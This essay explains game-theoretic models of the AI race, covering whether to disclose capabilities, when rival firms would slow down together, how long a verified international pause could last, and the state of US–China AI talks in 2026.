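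Disclosing capabilities compares better with keeping them private when luck matters more. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when m, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. They also prove that knowing their own capability never makes states safer, but a laboratory can hardly avoid learning what its own systems can do.

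Two Cold War episodes illustrate how disclosure can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States revived its own delayed satellite project. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it, and missile counts are a poor measure of accident risk.

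The danger is greater if the loser also runs risky tests. In the top row of the narrow range, the chance of disaster rises from 44% to 69% if the two states' safety counts equally no matter which one wins. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

This model does not include a treaty. Each state chooses its level of safety once and cannot make it depend on what the other does. For AI, this means publishing capabilities late in a close race, with no agreement to slow down, could make both sides less careful.

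### When would two companies slow down together?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow their progress so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and its chance per unit of time is called the hazard rate. "Racing" means going at full speed, and "pacing" means staying at the safety limit.

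Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed and that the hazard rate is the same anywhere beyond the line. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 40% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 30%. Profits therefore grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace. If the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing together is worth

1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

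years of current profit. Racing together is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + hazard rate), which is less than 10 once the hazard rate exceeds 5% a year.

A firm that is ahead and slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps gaining on it. Its own profit growth falls by 20 percentage points, so slowing down alone pays only when the hazard rate is above 20%. These two cutoffs divide the possibilities:

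| Hazard rate per year | Value of racing together | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest hidden lead time that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | Racing only | None |
| 6% | 9.1 | Racing or pacing | 8 months |
| 10% | 6.7 | Racing or pacing | 3.3 years |
| 25% | 3.3 | Pacing only | Any |

In the middle rows, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to, even if both know exactly how great the danger is.

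The last column comes from a version of the model in which a rival sees a new system only when the firm deploys it, some time after building it. This lag lets a firm speed up unseen and build a lead before its rival reacts. At a hazard rate of 6%, the prospect of a race deters firms from doing this only if the lag is shorter than about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the lag. With any lag, racing also remains an equilibrium at every hazard rate.

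Transparency looks better here than in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model because rivals can respond to what they see. A firm has less reason to accelerate suddenly if it knows its rival will notice. Disclosure is therefore more useful as part of an arrangement to slow down than as a substitute for one.

### If the companies estimate the danger differently

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard rate. They have no result for the case where the firms don't know it, so any conclusion about that case is an inference from the cutoffs in their model.

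Suppose that one firm puts the hazard rate at 10% a year and the other at 3%. The second firm thinks racing is worth 12.5 and pacing only 10, so it races. The first would prefer that they both pace, but it would slow down alone only if it put the hazard rate above 20%, so it races too. The less worried firm therefore decides the outcome for both, as in the unilateralist's curse.

Sharing evidence would help if it moved both estimates above 5%. If the pooled estimate were 4%, both firms would choose to race, and on that evidence at least the firms would be better off. Sharing evidence may change nothing when the firms disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently. The concerned and sceptical forecasters described earlier would probably fall on opposite sides of any such cutoff.

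The worried firm might also learn how dangerous its rival thinks the technology is by slowing down and watching the rival's response. If the rival slows down too and stays slow, it probably puts the hazard rate above 5%. The worried firm risks little by trying this if each firm can see the other's progress immediately. If the rival can race in secret for a year, the worried firm may fall far behind before it learns the answer. Secrecy about capabilities can therefore also stop rivals from learning each other's views of the danger.

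### How long could a pause last?

Even if two governments agreed to pause AI development, one might later resume it in secret. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long the threat of discovery could prevent this. The model has one country six months ahead of another, and the United States and China are the obvious candidates. Both stop improving their most capable systems for 36 months but continue safety research.

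At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. In Gan's calibration, 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the country ahead, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep doubling their computing power every six months during the pause. A secret programme that begins later therefore takes less time to catch up, which gives the other country less time to discover it and respond.

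Gan gives each outcome a payoff. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other does not respond in time, and 1 if both race. If the other side discovers the programme in time, it restarts its own and the race resumes. With p as the chance of timely discovery, a country complies if

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%. Monitoring does not need to catch every violation, but it must be more intensive when there is less time to catch one. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring.

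| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain ends at month 18.9, when catching up takes about 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could sustain cooperation through month 31.8. After that the model no longer applies, because the pause would be scheduled to end before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would agree to pause.

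The date also depends on other assumptions. If a country needed two months to restart its programme, the countries could sustain cooperation only through month 10.9. If they inspected and matched each other's safety research, they could cooperate through month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. Two countries with equal capability and computing power could cooperate through month 12.4 if a secret programme needed the equivalent of 12 months' full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead. Gan describes these dates as illustrations rather than forecasts, since nobody has measured the payoffs or the cost of monitoring.

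### What the pause model leaves out

In Gan's example, both countries agree that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both race and 10% if both pause. When cooperation can be supported depends heavily on these figures, and a greater danger does not always make cooperation easier. If racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the country ahead would rather stay paused than resume racing, so its threat to respond is not believable at first. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be supported only from then until month 10.4. If racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends at month 0.1.

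Gan does not study countries that disagree about these figures. But if one government believed the alarming figures and the other the mild ones, and each applied its own figures to both countries, there would be no date when both thought the arrangement could hold.

Hidden payoffs would also cause trouble. Gan sets the value of controlling the technology at 4 for each country. Suppose instead that the country behind might value it at 6, and only that country knows whether it does. If it does, deterring it requires at least a 44% chance of timely discovery. The other country can pay for that much monitoring just in case, but then cooperation stops being supportable before month 6. If it pays for only a 32% chance, its inspections may not deter its rival.

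The main analysis also leaves out the time it takes to reach an agreement, but its scenario suggests how much risk delay would add. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human experts in every field. Only a quarter of the hazard from the leading country's systems falls in roughly the first 15 months, which implies about a 29% chance of catastrophe in that period. If the world got through it, the chance of catastrophe in the last three months would be about 65%. Talks that took as long as those on the 1963 test ban would last longer than the whole transition.

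A late pause could also leave the parties less time to respond to a violation. While both countries race, the time the trailing country would need to catch up if the leader stopped falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9. The parties could have already run much of the risk they wanted to avoid by the time they sign.

### What can outsiders see?

A laboratory sees its new systems before outsiders do. It has their test results, knows about failures that did no visible harm, and can tell how much the systems are speeding up its own research. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish a laboratory's internal capabilities, which are often private, from its deployed ones, which customers and rivals can examine.

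Outsiders learn some of this from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and the safety tests they ran on it. A system card usually accompanies a release, so readers learn less from it about what the company is building next. The developer also chooses which results to describe, and the unravelling argument fails if readers don't know which tests the developer ran.

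Incident reports are more believable in one respect, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. But an absence of reports could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed, or that the company kept quiet. Reports of past incidents may also be of little help in estimating the chance of a much larger accident with a more capable system.

Outside evaluators can check part of what a developer claims. In May 2026, one of them, METR, published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Fudenberg and Koh cite it as evidence of the gap between internal and public systems. An evaluator with regular access could report how quickly a laboratory is advancing without revealing its methods, but a foreign government might not believe the report. Chinese officials might distrust an American evaluator who works inside an American company,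 much as the Soviet side distrusted American seismic data in 1959.

Two international efforts try to give governments a common starting point. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarize the evidence regularly. These efforts can narrow disagreements over published findings, but they cannot compel a company to hand over results it has kept private. They therefore come closer to pooling public knowledge than to pooling the private signals in the running example.

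### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After their September meeting in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. Their accounts differ slightly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls the talks an AI dialogue.

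On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the two countries' interests would not always align.

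Governments that exchange testing methods are more likely to draw the same conclusion from a result. They can share these methods without revealing how their own systems performed, but neither side can learn what the other has found from the methods alone.

The two governments could share private information quickly through the incident channel, but each would still decide what to report. If one reported only accidents that the other would have noticed anyway, the channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding but would reveal little about the underlying risk.

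Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to China's state news agency, Xi called for the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on basic safety limits, but this is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November.

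Governments can more easily promise to keep humans involved in military decisions than to slow AI development. They may want to keep control of their weapons whatever they think of the wider danger, and the promise does not require them to stop building more capable systems. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector would have to know how a commander had used the software.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry objected and threatened countermeasures, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. In Gan's model, such limits have two opposing effects on a later pause. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, which leaves more time to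 discover a secret programme. But if the leader also becomes more likely to win a race, the follower gains less from a pause and is more tempted to break it. When Gan raises the leader's share of control after a race from 50% to 55%, the last date for cooperation moves up from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

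### Is missing information the obstacle?

The strongest reason to think so is that the companies with the best evidence also have the most to gain or lose from what others believe. A leading developer that warns of danger may be sincere, or it may want rules that hold back its competitors. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who say that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Outsiders who suspect this motive will discount the developer's warning, just as the leader discounts the laggard's warning in the running example. Evidence that outsiders could check for themselves would give them less reason to do so.

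Public statements by officials point more towards interests. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", and he opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Alarming evidence might change his judgement of the danger, but it might not change the value he places on being ahead.

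Many opponents of restraint argue instead that a rival would carry on. This could be a claim about the rival's hidden intentions, which the rival might disprove by slowing down first, or about incentives that everyone already understands. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm facing a hazard rate of 10% is right to expect its rival to race if the rival expects the same of it, although both know the danger and would prefer to pace.

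Analysts who stress interests can also cite the order in which the two governments have made progress. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. If secrecy about the danger were the main problem, the governments might instead start by comparing evidence. They have taken a modest step towards this by planning to exchange testing practices, so their behaviour fits both explanations to some degree.

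The case for blaming verification is stronger. In Gan's model, neither country doubts the danger, but the pause still fails once monitoring costs more than it is worth. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. These employees have unusually good access to private evidence, and they asked for a way to make restraint workable. They may have thought the public evidence was already alarming enough.

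Verification and private information are hard to separate completely, because a country that cannot check its rival's computing centres does not know what happens inside them. But a better estimate of the danger would not provide that information.

The pause that Gan's paper examines would require inspectors to count chips and audit data centres. He considers only the resources this would take, but Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that inspections could also create a security risk, because inspectors might learn where a country keeps its most important computers and how to disable them. A government that accepted the estimate of the danger, wanted the pause and could pay for inspections might therefore still refuse them.
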